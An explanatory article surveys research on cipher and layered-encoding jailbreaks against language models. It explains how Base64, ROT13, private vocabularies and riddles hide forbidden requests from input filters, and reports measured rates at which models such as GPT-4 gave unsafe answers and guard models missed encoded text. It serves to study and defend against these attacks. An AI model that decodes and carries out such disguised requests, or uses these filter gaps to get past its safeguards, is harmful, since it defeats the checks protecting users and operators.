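# Layered-cipher jailbreaks and why safety filters miss them

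## Encoded requests and the checks they pass through

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its safety rules forbid, such as helping with weapons, fraud or break-ins. In many jailbreaks, the user sets up a role-play or poses as a researcher. In others, the user disguises the forbidden request by rewriting it in a code, and adds a decoding instruction that tells the model how to recover it. In the layered version, the user applies two or more codes in turn, and the model has to undo them in reverse order.

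Many services check a prompt before the model answers it. A coded prompt can look harmless during this check and pass, because the forbidden request appears in plain form only when the model decodes it.

Most definitions of a jailbreak are based on its goal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more exact definition that fits coded requests especially well. If a prompt P asks for something the model has learnt to refuse, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a different prompt, P′. For a coded request, P′ is the coded text plus the decoding instruction, and the user never sends P itself.

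### Three places to stop a request

A request can pass through three checks before the user receives an answer. The input filter checks the prompt before the model answers it. This filter may be a list of banned words or a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. Tafreshian (2025) points out in *RoguePrompt*, a study of a two-layer cipher attack, that the input filter has to work fast and at scale. Operators often tune it to avoid blocking innocent users, which leaves attackers a stable range of accepted prompts to probe.

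The model may still refuse a request that gets past the input filter, because developers train it to decline forbidden requests. If it answers, an output filter checks the response, either before the user receives it or while it streams onto the screen. Output checks take time and computing power, and Tafreshian notes that operators often apply them selectively.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has all three. Its classifiers look for harmful requests and outputs, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the model is also trained to decline. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

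Real systems often have more parts than this. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six kinds of defence, including rewriting the prompt before the model gets it and revising the answer afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a step in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of the conversation after each response. The assessment helps reviewers find misuse, but it comes too late to block that response.

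An exchange classifier is a filter that judges the prompt and the answer together. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first assesses the prompt alone, then judges each piece of the answer together with the prompt as the model writes.

### What it takes to undo a code

The word "code" covers several methods that differ in what a reader needs to undo them. To undo an encoding, a reader needs only its rule, which is public. Base64, the usual example, carries data through systems that accept only plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) gives the standard procedure, which splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and looks up each group in a table of 64 printable characters. "Name three rivers" becomes TmFtZSB0aHJlZSByaXZlcnM=, which looks like noise but can be reversed by anyone with the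 table. Josefsson warns that such an encoding hides information from the eye but provides no "computational confidentiality". People have revealed their passwords by posting encoded records of a network exchange, unaware that the encoding did not protect them.

A cipher rewrites text to hide its meaning. ROT13, one of the simplest, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Name three rivers" becomes "Anzr guerr eviref". A reader who recognises ROT13 can decode it without a key. Other classical ciphers use a key, such as a word that sets how far each letter moves, but given enough text, a patient reader can often work out the key from patterns that remain in the encoded text.

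Strong encryption, the kind that protects bank transfers, also uses a public rule, but no known method can recover the text in a practical amount of time without the secret key.

These jailbreaks mostly use weak ciphers. The model has to decode the request with what the prompt gives it, so any key must be in the prompt, where the input filter can also read it. Strong encryption would gain the attacker little, because the key would still be exposed and the model would have to do a long calculation in which a single error ruins the result. A filter that knew the decoding rule and applied it could therefore read the request, which means the request is not secret from the filter in the cryptographic sense.

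### One request along the path

Suppose a chatbot's rules forbid any talk of rivers. A user types "Name three rivers", and either the input filter blocks the prompt or the model declines. The user then encodes the sentence in Base64 and asks the model to decode and answer it.

The input filter now receives an ordinary English instruction followed by 24 characters of apparent noise. The word "rivers" is not there. A word list finds nothing, and a classifier finds something only if it can decode Base64 or has learnt to treat such strings as suspicious. If the filter does not block the prompt and it reaches the model, the attempt has achieved **bypass**. (Anthropic notes that people sometimes use "bypass" as a synonym for "jailbreak". As the name of a stage it covers only this step.)

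The model then decodes the string. "Name three rivers" now exists in plain form inside the service for the first time, after the input filter has finished. The model may write the sentence out, or it may go straight to the answer, in which case the plain request exists only in the model's internal computation and never as text that a filter could check. Recovering the request accurately, by either route, is called **reconstruction**. A model that arrives at "Name three riders" has failed at this stage, and its answer will be harmless but won't address the original request.

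After recovering the request, the model either declines it or names the Rhine, the Danube and the Loire. Carrying out the recovered request, here by naming the rivers, is called **execution**.

The output filter then checks the answer, and it should easily catch three river names in plain English. But if the user also asked for the answer in Base64, the text is as unreadable to the output filter as the request was to the input filter. Cunningham and colleagues describe a harder case, in which attackers had a model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer was recognizably harmful only when read alongside the prompt. They built their exchange classifier partly to catch such answers. They also found that requests scattered in fragments through a long prompt often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the model tended to reassemble the fragments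 in forms that resembled ciphers the classifier could already recognize.

Tafreshian measures bypass, reconstruction and execution separately, and counts an attempt as a full success only if all three occur in that attempt. A reply that carries out only part of the request fails at execution. An outside tester sees only the reply, so Tafreshian infers bypass from the absence of a block or an immediate refusal, and reconstruction from whether the reply contains or implies the right request. If the model decodes the request correctly but replies only "I can't help with that", the attempt may be recorded as blocked by the filter, even though the filter let it through and refusal training stopped it.

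### Where the idea came from

Wei and colleagues asked why a model that refuses a request in plain English will sometimes answer the same request in another form. They proposed two ways safety training fails.

One reason encoded requests can succeed is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covers. Large models probably learn Base64 during pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses an enormous and varied body of text. Safety training comes later, covers much less, and probably includes nothing as unnatural as an instruction in Base64. The model can then follow an encoded request without having been taught to refuse one.

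The other failure, competing objectives, can occur even when the request is not disguised. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing. The instruction looks innocent, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues found that the content of the opening mattered. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 22% of prompts when told to begin agreeably, compared with 6% when told to begin with a neutral "Hello!"

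The researchers' main test used 32 harmful prompts based on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) by OpenAI and Anthropic. They sent each prompt in plain form and under a range of attacks, then sorted the replies by hand into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases. The table gives the plain and Base64 results, with the percentages answered, refused and unclear in each cell.

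| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64 request, plain answer | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, appeared safest only because it mostly could not follow Base64. GPT-4 could, so the encoding could be used to attack it. Both stronger models usually could not follow ROT13, with 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's unclear. Wei and colleagues guessed that a later model might manage it, and concluded that greater scale can create new weaknesses as well as fix old ones.

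The table also shows that the mismatch was only partial, since GPT-4 refused two thirds of the requests even when both request and answer were in Base64. Refusal training may have carried over to Base64 to some extent, or the odd-looking input may have been enough to trigger a refusal whatever its content. The labels cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record how the model replied, not what it had decoded. Wei and colleagues also did not score the accuracy of the forbidden answers. Because both companies kept their training methods private, there was only indirect support for mismatched generalization as the explanation.

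Encoding was far more effective when combined with other methods. Attacks that combined Base64 with methods that exploit competing objectives got forbidden answers from GPT-4 on up to 94% of the prompts. For each of the 32 prompts, at least one attack in the collection worked on each model.

These numbers describe GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which date from the spring of 2023, and developers have since had years to train against Base64 in particular. Anthropic reported that when an outside partner tested Fable 5 in 2026, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The announcement does not name the techniques, so the result is only weak evidence about how the model handles encoded requests.

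The explanation has lasted better than the figures. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues soon extended it to whole conversations in cipher in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023). NIST adopted both failures as categories in its catalogue of attacks and lists Base64 and ROT13 under mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two failures, and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

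The experiments in *Jailbroken* tested whether models refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues did not test filters, but they argued that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Safety mechanisms therefore need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, a principle they called "safety-capability parity". This argument places the weakness at the input filter, whereas mismatched generalization places it in the model's own refusal. An encoded request that gets a forbidden answer may have succeeded because the filter missed it, because the model failed to refuse it, or both.

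## How text is hidden in layers and how models recover it

An encoding is a function with an inverse, called its decoder. A layered encoding applies a second encoding to the output of the first. If p is the plain text and E1 and E2 are the two encodings, the coded text is c = E2(E1(p)). A reader recovers the plain text by applying the second decoder, D2, and then the first, D1, so p = D1(D2(c)).

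ROT13 turns "water the plants" into "jngre gur cynagf", and Base64 turns that into "am5ncmUgZ3VyIGN5bmFnZg==". Decoding the Base64 gives "jngre gur cynagf", and applying ROT13 restores the original sentence. A reader who starts with ROT13 instead gets "nz5apzHtM3IlVTA5ozSaMt==", which still looks like Base64 but no longer decodes to readable text. Its first byte decodes to 159, above 122, the highest ASCII code for an English letter.

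The order of the layers does not always matter. Writing a sentence backwards and applying ROT13 gives the same result in either order, because reversal only moves the letters and ROT13 only substitutes them. Some layers also combine or cancel out. A shift of three places followed by a shift of five is the same as a shift of eight, and applying ROT13 twice gives back the original. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how well they hide the text.

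Layers can also make the text longer. ROT13 leaves "water the plants" at 16 characters. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters and pads the last group if it is short, so the 16 characters become 24. A second round of Base64 makes 32, and a tenth makes 344. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two symbols, so it doubles the length every time. A short program can undo all of these layers without error. A language model without such a program has to get each symbol right, so longer text gives it more chances to make a mistake.

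### What the prompt has to supply

Some ways of hiding text require more detailed decoding instructions than others. For a known encoding such as Base64 or Morse code, the instruction only has to name the encoding, and a capable model may recognise it without being told.

Letter substitution ranges from easy to laborious. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places, so only 25 exist, and a single number identifies the one used. A fully scrambled alphabet is one of about 4 × 10²⁶ possibilities, and the prompt has to include the whole substitution table or enough examples to work it out.

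Splitting breaks up the words without changing the letters. The prompt might contain "ants", "wa" and "ter the pl" in separate places, with an instruction to join them in a certain order.

A prompt can also teach the model a private vocabulary. If "paint" stands for "water" and "chairs" for "plants", then "water the plants" becomes "paint the chairs". The result is fluent English with no strange characters, and decoding it takes two substitutions, while a letter cipher would take fourteen, one for each letter.

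A puzzle leaves the word out and describes what it refers to, as in "water the things that grow in pots on a windowsill". The formula for layers does not cover this case because there is no decoder D to run. The solver has to infer the word from knowledge of what people usually grow on windowsills.

### Memory and working out

Language models read text in tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can still identify the letters within them. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, which ruled out an inability to identify letters as a reason for them to fail at letter ciphers.

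The researchers then had the two models decode 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers. Every prompt stated the shift and showed an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of one, 76% at three, and at least half at 13, but under 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of two. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

Shifting letters by two takes the same skill as shifting by one or three, but one, three and 13 are the most common shifts in a large sample of web text. Tutorials tend to start with a shift of one, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 seems to have relied largely on examples in its training text. Its performance did not match the frequencies exactly, since it did better on one and three than on 13, which is by far the most common. *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that the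 models' training text may have had a different mix of documents from the web sample.

Memory is only part of the explanation, because models do much better when they write out their steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave models single seven-letter words to decode, with an example that decoded a word one letter at a time. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without the steps, but averaged 32% across all shifts with them. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

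GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from one to 12, then recovered towards 25. This suggests that it was taking the shorter way round the alphabet, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. A shift of n would then take the smaller of n and 26 − n steps, and each step can go wrong. Some errors came from taking the right number of steps in the wrong direction. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest, and this again points to memory. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

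Prabhakar and colleagues also told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy dropped to about what it had been with no steps, so GPT-4 relied on writing out the actual letters. If the same held for a hidden request in an unfamiliar cipher, the model would have to write out the request where a safety check could scan it.

Some evidence suggests that models can also decode silently. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguised ordinary tasks with substitutions that models had to learn from examples in the prompt. Six models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible than when it was not, and an analysis of the models' internals found signs of decoding. The small gain suggests that models were still weak at silently decoding a new code.

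Developers later trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on one of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On easy sentences, the model decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the much more common shift of 13. On less predictable sentences it did worse at 12, and it generally used far more reasoning tokens on the rare shift. Much of the decoding now relied on reasoning rather than memory.

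Current models can recover nearly all text hidden in plain encodings. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, used Base64 and hexadecimal strings as a control. Claude recovered 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and GPT and Gemini recovered all 87. Each model missed at most three of the 56 hexadecimal messages. Each message had only one layer, in a very common format, so the scores do not carry over to a stack of unusual ciphers.

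Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested 28 ciphers in *All Code, No Thought* and found that models that translated ciphered text accurately could still do much worse at maths when they had to reason in it, except in well-known ciphers such as ROT13.

### How errors add up, and how context repairs them

Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of decoding a 60-letter sentence without a mistake is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 0.95 per letter, it is under 5%. If a second layer has the same length and the model again decodes each letter with probability 0.99, the chance of decoding both layers without a mistake is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

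The effect of an error also depends on the encoding. In a shift cipher, a wrong letter affects only itself, but in Base64, a wrong character can corrupt two neighbouring bytes, and a missing character shifts the grouping of everything after it. An early error in the outer layer can leave the inner decoder with nothing usable.

In practice models do better than this on ordinary sentences, because the letters are not independent. Someone who decodes "water the plamts" knows what the sentence should be. *Embers of Autoregression* puts the idea in terms of Bayes' rule:

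P(text | code) ∝ P(code | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the code. The second measures how likely that text was to begin with. If the model applied the cipher perfectly, only one candidate would fit and the second factor would make no difference. If it is unsure of a letter, several candidates remain and the likelier one has an advantage. Suppose the decoded letters favour "staz" over "stay" by ten to one, but "stay" is a thousand times commoner. Then "stay" wins by a hundred to one. (The model need not do this sum. It only has to behave as though it did.)

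Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 made such repairs. With ROT13 and common words, it gave the right final answer in 70 cases out of 100, and in 55 of those 70 the letters it had just written down were wrong. With nonsense strings, it was right 26 times out of 100, and 19 of those were repairs. It also sometimes changed a string that was already right, which spoiled 14 of the 100 nonsense strings at a shift of four.

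Later models still handle likely text better than unlikely text. The accuracy of o1-preview on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. When it could show its working, it decoded every English text at a shift of three, but only 28% of the nonsense texts. At a shift of six, it decoded 80% of the English texts and 40% of the nonsense ones. GPT-4o also almost always wrote out a correct table of which letter stood for which, but could then fail to apply it. When the prompt asked for the table and the answer together, it got 10% of the English texts right at a shift of six, averaged over encoding and decoding.

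*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, shows that context helps only up to a point. It enciphered 262 short texts in nine ways and gave models three solved examples from which to infer the rule. The best of 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 45% exactly right. OpenAI's o1 got 41% and GPT-4o under 9%.

The researchers compared texts averaging 70 characters with texts averaging 182, and o1's accuracy fell from 48% on the short texts to 34% on the long ones. If its errors had been independent from letter to letter, its accuracy on the long texts would have been about 15%. Claude 3.5's accuracy barely fell. Context probably explains part of why length mattered less than independent errors would imply, but the scores also average over ciphers that a model had mastered and ciphers it could not do, and length makes little difference to either.

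A more direct test added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, which makes guessing less useful. Claude 3.5's score fell from 59% to 25%. Li and colleagues also saw models decode part of a text and fill in the rest from its meaning, sometimes with a synonym of the right word. Models often got names wrong, and scores dropped when the cipher covered digits as well as letters. A sentence with a wrong name or number usually still makes sense, so the context doesn't reveal the mistake.

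Wrong decodings can be hard to spot because they may still read fluently. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 decoded an enciphered version of "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent", which is nearly fluent but unrelated to the original. A model that decodes a hidden request imperfectly will probably recover the general subject but lose the details, though in an unfamiliar cipher it can lose the subject too.

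*CipherBank* required models to infer the cipher's rule, which a jailbreak prompt usually states. When Li and colleagues named the cipher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained 32 percentage points, o1-mini gained 14, and Claude 3.5 gained only five. Decoding instructions seem to help most when a model can reason through the steps.

### Conversations in cipher

The first large study of ciphers as jailbreaks came before reasoning models. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues built CipherChat, in which the user and the model both write in cipher throughout. A standing instruction tells the model it is an expert in the cipher, explains how the cipher works, and shows a few enciphered exchanges with unsafe answers. The user then sends a request, and an ordinary program decodes the model's reply.

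The requests came from a Chinese safety benchmark, which the researchers also translated into English. For each cipher, people read 50 replies about crime and counted the natural and relevant ones as valid. GPT-4 then judged whether replies to a larger set of 199 crime requests were unsafe. In the researchers' check, its judgments matched human ones about 96% of the time. The table gives percentages for the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid replies.

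| Form of the conversation | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| English, plain, with unsafe examples | 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| English, Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0 | 24 | – | – |
| English, Morse code | 0 | 86 | – | 55.3 |
| English, Caesar (shift of three) | 0 | 94 | – | 73.4 |
| English, ASCII codes | 48 | 100 | 37.2 | 68.3 |
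| English, SelfCipher | 100 | 96 | 38.2 | 70.9 |
| Chinese, plain | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese, plain, with unsafe examples | 100 | 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinese, GBK codes | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Chinese, ASCII codes | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| Chinese, UTF codes | 52 | 98 | 39.2 | 46.2 |
| Chinese, Unicode codes | 72 | 98 | 26.6 | 10.7 |
| Chinese, SelfCipher | 100 | 100 | 35.7 | 53.3 |

With the Caesar cipher, GPT-3.5 gave no valid replies. GPT-4 gave valid replies 94% of the time, and 73% of its replies to the larger set were unsafe. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with Base64, where the weakest model was safe only because it could not follow the code.

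A valid reply is weaker evidence of decoding than an exact transcription, because a model can reply sensibly when it has understood only the gist. Relevant refusals also evidently counted as valid, since plain requests scored 100% for validity while producing no unsafe answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, the same version of GPT-4 decoded 76% of sentences exactly at a shift of three, well short of 94%, although the prompts and sentences were different.

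Models could also understand an encoded request and still answer safely. GPT-4 gave valid replies to 98% of the Chinese requests in Unicode, but only 11% of its replies were unsafe, a lower rate than GPT-3.5's. Claude 2 handled English in ASCII codes almost as well as GPT-4, with 96% valid replies, and none of its replies were unsafe.

Whether GPT-4 complied depended heavily on the unsafe examples. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies fell from 73% to 26% in the Caesar cipher and from 68% to 2% in ASCII codes. In plain text, unsafe examples had almost no effect. CipherChat's headline figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the cipher and the unsafe examples, and overstate the effect of the cipher alone.

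SelfCipher encodes nothing. Its instruction describes the model as an expert in an unspecified "Cipher Code", but the examples, the request and the reply are all in ordinary language. GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time in English, more often than with Morse or ASCII. When the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" in the instruction, the rate fell to 1%.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the instruction evokes the model's own "secret cipher". They report that GPT-4 under this instruction would exchange strings of gibberish with the user. A simpler reading is that talk of ciphers put the model into a role in which it followed the bad examples, much as other role-play jailbreaks do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A filter for English text could have processed every word of a SelfCipher prompt, so the prompt's success is not evidence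 about the effect of hiding text. It also raises the possibility that part of the real ciphers' effect came from the role rather than the encoding.

The researchers also invented a cipher with a random alphabet, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. GPT-4 could not use it even when given more than ten examples. They concluded that models rely on ciphers learned in training, at least when the cipher works letter by letter.

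### Custom and layered ciphers

Models decoded whole-word substitutions much more easily. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The models decoded 45% of sentences in common encodings, 25% in uncommon ones, and 16% in ones the researchers had devised. Replacing the sentences with random characters cut the average decoding rate by 23 percentage points, which again shows how much decoding depends on context.

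They then enciphered 50 harmful requests and measured how often each model decoded the request and how often another model judged the reply unsafe. GPT-4o decoded Base64 every time but gave unsafe replies to only 10% of those requests. It decoded 98% of the requests written with a private vocabulary, and 40% of the replies were unsafe. Handa and colleagues take this to mean that safety training had caught up with the well-known encodings. The figures fit that explanation but do not confirm it, because the details of the training are still private.

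For the layered version, they combined the private vocabulary with a second cipher. The table shows the highest percentage of unsafe replies they found for each model. The last column shows how often the model fully decoded the request in its most successful layered test.

| Model | No cipher | Best single cipher | Best layered pair | Decoded, best layered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 | 78 | 92 |
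| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 66 | 32 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 88 | 46 | 0 |

Adding a layer nearly doubled the attack's success rate against GPT-4o, the one model that could still decode the result, but made the attack less successful against the other three. The abstract's claim that layered ciphers "increase the chance of jailbreaking" therefore holds for only one of the four models. Even against GPT-4o, the gain required an easy pair of ciphers. With the hardest pair, GPT-4o decoded nothing, and only 8% of its replies were unsafe.

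The two Llama models gave many unsafe replies even without a cipher. The researchers had included a sentence in every request to push the model towards a full answer, and that was often enough to get an unsafe reply from these models. Most single ciphers lowered the attack's success rate, presumably because the models could no longer tell what the user wanted.

Oddly, Gemini and the smaller Llama gave some unsafe replies to layered requests they never decoded. Handa and colleagues read some replies to single ciphers and found that models had often recovered part of a sentence and inferred the rest. This is the same repair from context, and it means that a strict count of decoded requests understates how many the models understood in substance. The added sentence may also have revealed the topic, and a reply can be unsafe without answering the hidden request. The published averages do not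 show which unsafe replies followed a correct decoding, so they cannot separate these cases.

In the layered tests, the second cipher could cover either the sentence or the list of word meanings. GPT-4o decoded more when it covered the sentence, with 80% against 54% in one pairing and 26% against 2% in another. This comparison isolates the effect of context, because the model can use the other words in a sentence to identify each one but has to decode each list entry on its own.

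### Hiding a word in a puzzle

*The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) treats ciphers as one form of a broader method called a task-in-prompt attack, in which the user replaces the telling word in a request with a small task whose answer is that word. The task may be a cipher, a riddle or a few lines of computer code. The model has to solve it and use the answer without writing it out.

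The researchers tried ten kinds of task on six models, with four forbidden goals and three levels of hint. When asked directly, the models refused in all 100 attempts per question. With the best task for each goal, GPT-4o gave a forbidden answer in 67% to 94% of attempts, according to a judging model whose judgments matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 samples. Riddles and code tended to work best, and simple letter ciphers such as Caesar and Atbash worked less well.

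Berezin and colleagues explain this by silent decoding, in which the model works out the word internally, in a single step, as it writes the answer. This seems to conflict with the asterisk experiment, in which GPT-4 could not decode most shift ciphers without writing the letters down. Riddles may be the stronger attack because they need no letter-by-letter decoding. A model trained on millions of descriptions of houseplants can get from "things that grow in pots on a windowsill" to "plants" without intermediate steps.

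However, the model may not need to solve the task. At the easiest hint level, the prompt gave away the solution. The rest of the request was also usually in plain language, which narrows the possible answers considerably. For example, most people could fill the gap in "water the ___ before they wilt" without looking at the riddle.

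## Why input filters approve text that the model can decode

Suppose a chatbot isn't allowed to talk about plants, and a user asks it to decode and answer d2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==, which is "water the plants" in Base64. How much an input filter can detect in this prompt depends on how the filter works.

A keyword list does not find "plants" in the encoded prompt, so the prompt passes. The operator could add the word's Base64 form, cGxhbnRz, to the list, but that string is not in the prompt either. Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the same word is encoded differently depending on where in the sentence it starts. Applying ROT13 before Base64 would change the string again.

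A small trained classifier converts the prompt into tokens and then into numbers, which it compares with patterns from its training examples. Encoded text breaks into unusual fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage that came to 128 tokens in English and 294 in a shift cipher. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built around a model with only 33 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and reports that the model's numerical representations of encoded prompts are much like those of harmless ones. Such a classifier may detect that the text is unusual, but it cannot identify the subject.

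A guard model is a language model trained to judge prompts. It can read the English instruction and may recognise the string as Base64. But many guards output only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so they cannot write out the decoded letters. GPT-4 could not decode most shift ciphers without writing the letters down, and guards are usually much smaller than GPT-4.

Each of these filters judges a string, but the harm lies in what the model computes from it, which the string alone does not determine. For example, moving every letter of "cheer" seven places forward gives "jolly", so "cheer" can mean either word depending on the instruction that comes with it. The filter receives the same instruction as the model but does not do the same computation. *TrajGuard* (2026), a study of a monitor that watches the model as it writes, found that the harmful meaning of a ciphered prompt appears in the model's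 internal states during the answer, although the prompt stays in cipher.

### How guard models do on encoded text

Guards that work well on plain English can miss nearly all harmful requests when the text is encoded. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard from Meta, on 1,879 harmful requests. It blocked 82% of them in plain English, but only 2.6% in Base64 and 4.8% in a Caesar cipher. It wrongly flagged 0.13% of 2,000 harmless plain-English requests, but the study did not measure false alarms on harmless encoded text.

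*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in 19 disguises. Each prompt named the encoding but did not ask for it to be decoded. Neither guard blocked any requests in Base64, Morse code or nine other letter and byte codes. Llama Guard blocked two requests in ROT13, and WildGuard blocked none.

The guards did much better on lighter disguises that leave the words partly intact. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each guard blocked, and the percentage it blocked of 100 harmless requests on the same topics.

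| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |

Llama Guard's false-alarm rate in plain English was 23% here and 0.13% in the *DecipherGuard* test. Most of the difference comes from the choice of harmless requests. The *DecipherGuard* test used everyday instructions, while the harmless requests in the table involve sensitive subjects. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of harmless requests the filter was tested on.

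A guard that approves a ciphered request may have failed to read it, or may have read it and made the wrong decision. *Unread or Unenforced?* tried to distinguish these cases by looking for signs of harmful content in the guards' internal activity. For text with invisible characters, about 8 in 100 harmful requests left such signs in Llama Guard and 7 in WildGuard, and the guards approved them anyway. The method could not distinguish the cases for true ciphers. An early analysis suggested that Llama Guard had read 77% of the requests in one shift cipher but blocked none. The researchers discarded that result because the model underlying Llama Guard could not decode the cipher, so the signs probably came from surface features of the text.

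Judging by their underlying models, Llama Guard and WildGuard probably could not decode most of the 19 disguises. Llama Guard's underlying model decoded none of the requests in 12 of them, and WildGuard's decoded none in 14. Training the guards to make stricter decisions would not help with text they cannot read.

More capable filters catch more encrypted requests. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on several attacks, including CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and supplies a function for decrypting it. The table shows the percentage of CodeChameleon prompts aimed at GPT-4o that each filter flagged, and its results on ordinary prompts.

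| Filter | Encrypted prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 10 | 77 | 5 |
| Llama Guard | 39 | 96 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 0 | 97 | 12 |
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 100 | 47 | 6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 97 | 99 | 14 |

Prompt Guard got a perfect score only because it flagged everything. InjecGuard caught every encrypted prompt but fewer than half of the harmful prompts in plain text, so it was probably reacting to the form of the attack rather than the request inside. The reasoning model o3 did well on both, but it took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in seven.

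Training a guard on disguised text also helps, but with more false alarms. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard on Russian and English text, including disguised examples of both harmful and harmless requests. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in clean Russian, but 26.2% when the same requests looked as if someone had typed them with the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake Russian speakers often make. In the same tests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged more requests of both kinds when the text was disguised. It missed fewer harmful requests (16%, down from 38%), but its false alarms rose from 7% to 24%.

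### The gap in resources

A filter runs on every request, and the user has to wait for it. Ahmed and colleagues put the limit for real-time services at about 100 milliseconds. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has at most 86 million parameters, reads no more than 512 tokens at a time and takes 19 to 92 milliseconds per prompt. A chatbot's main model can be thousands of times larger and can spend minutes reasoning about one request. An operator could use an equally powerful model as the filter, but every request would then cost roughly twice as much and take longer to answer.

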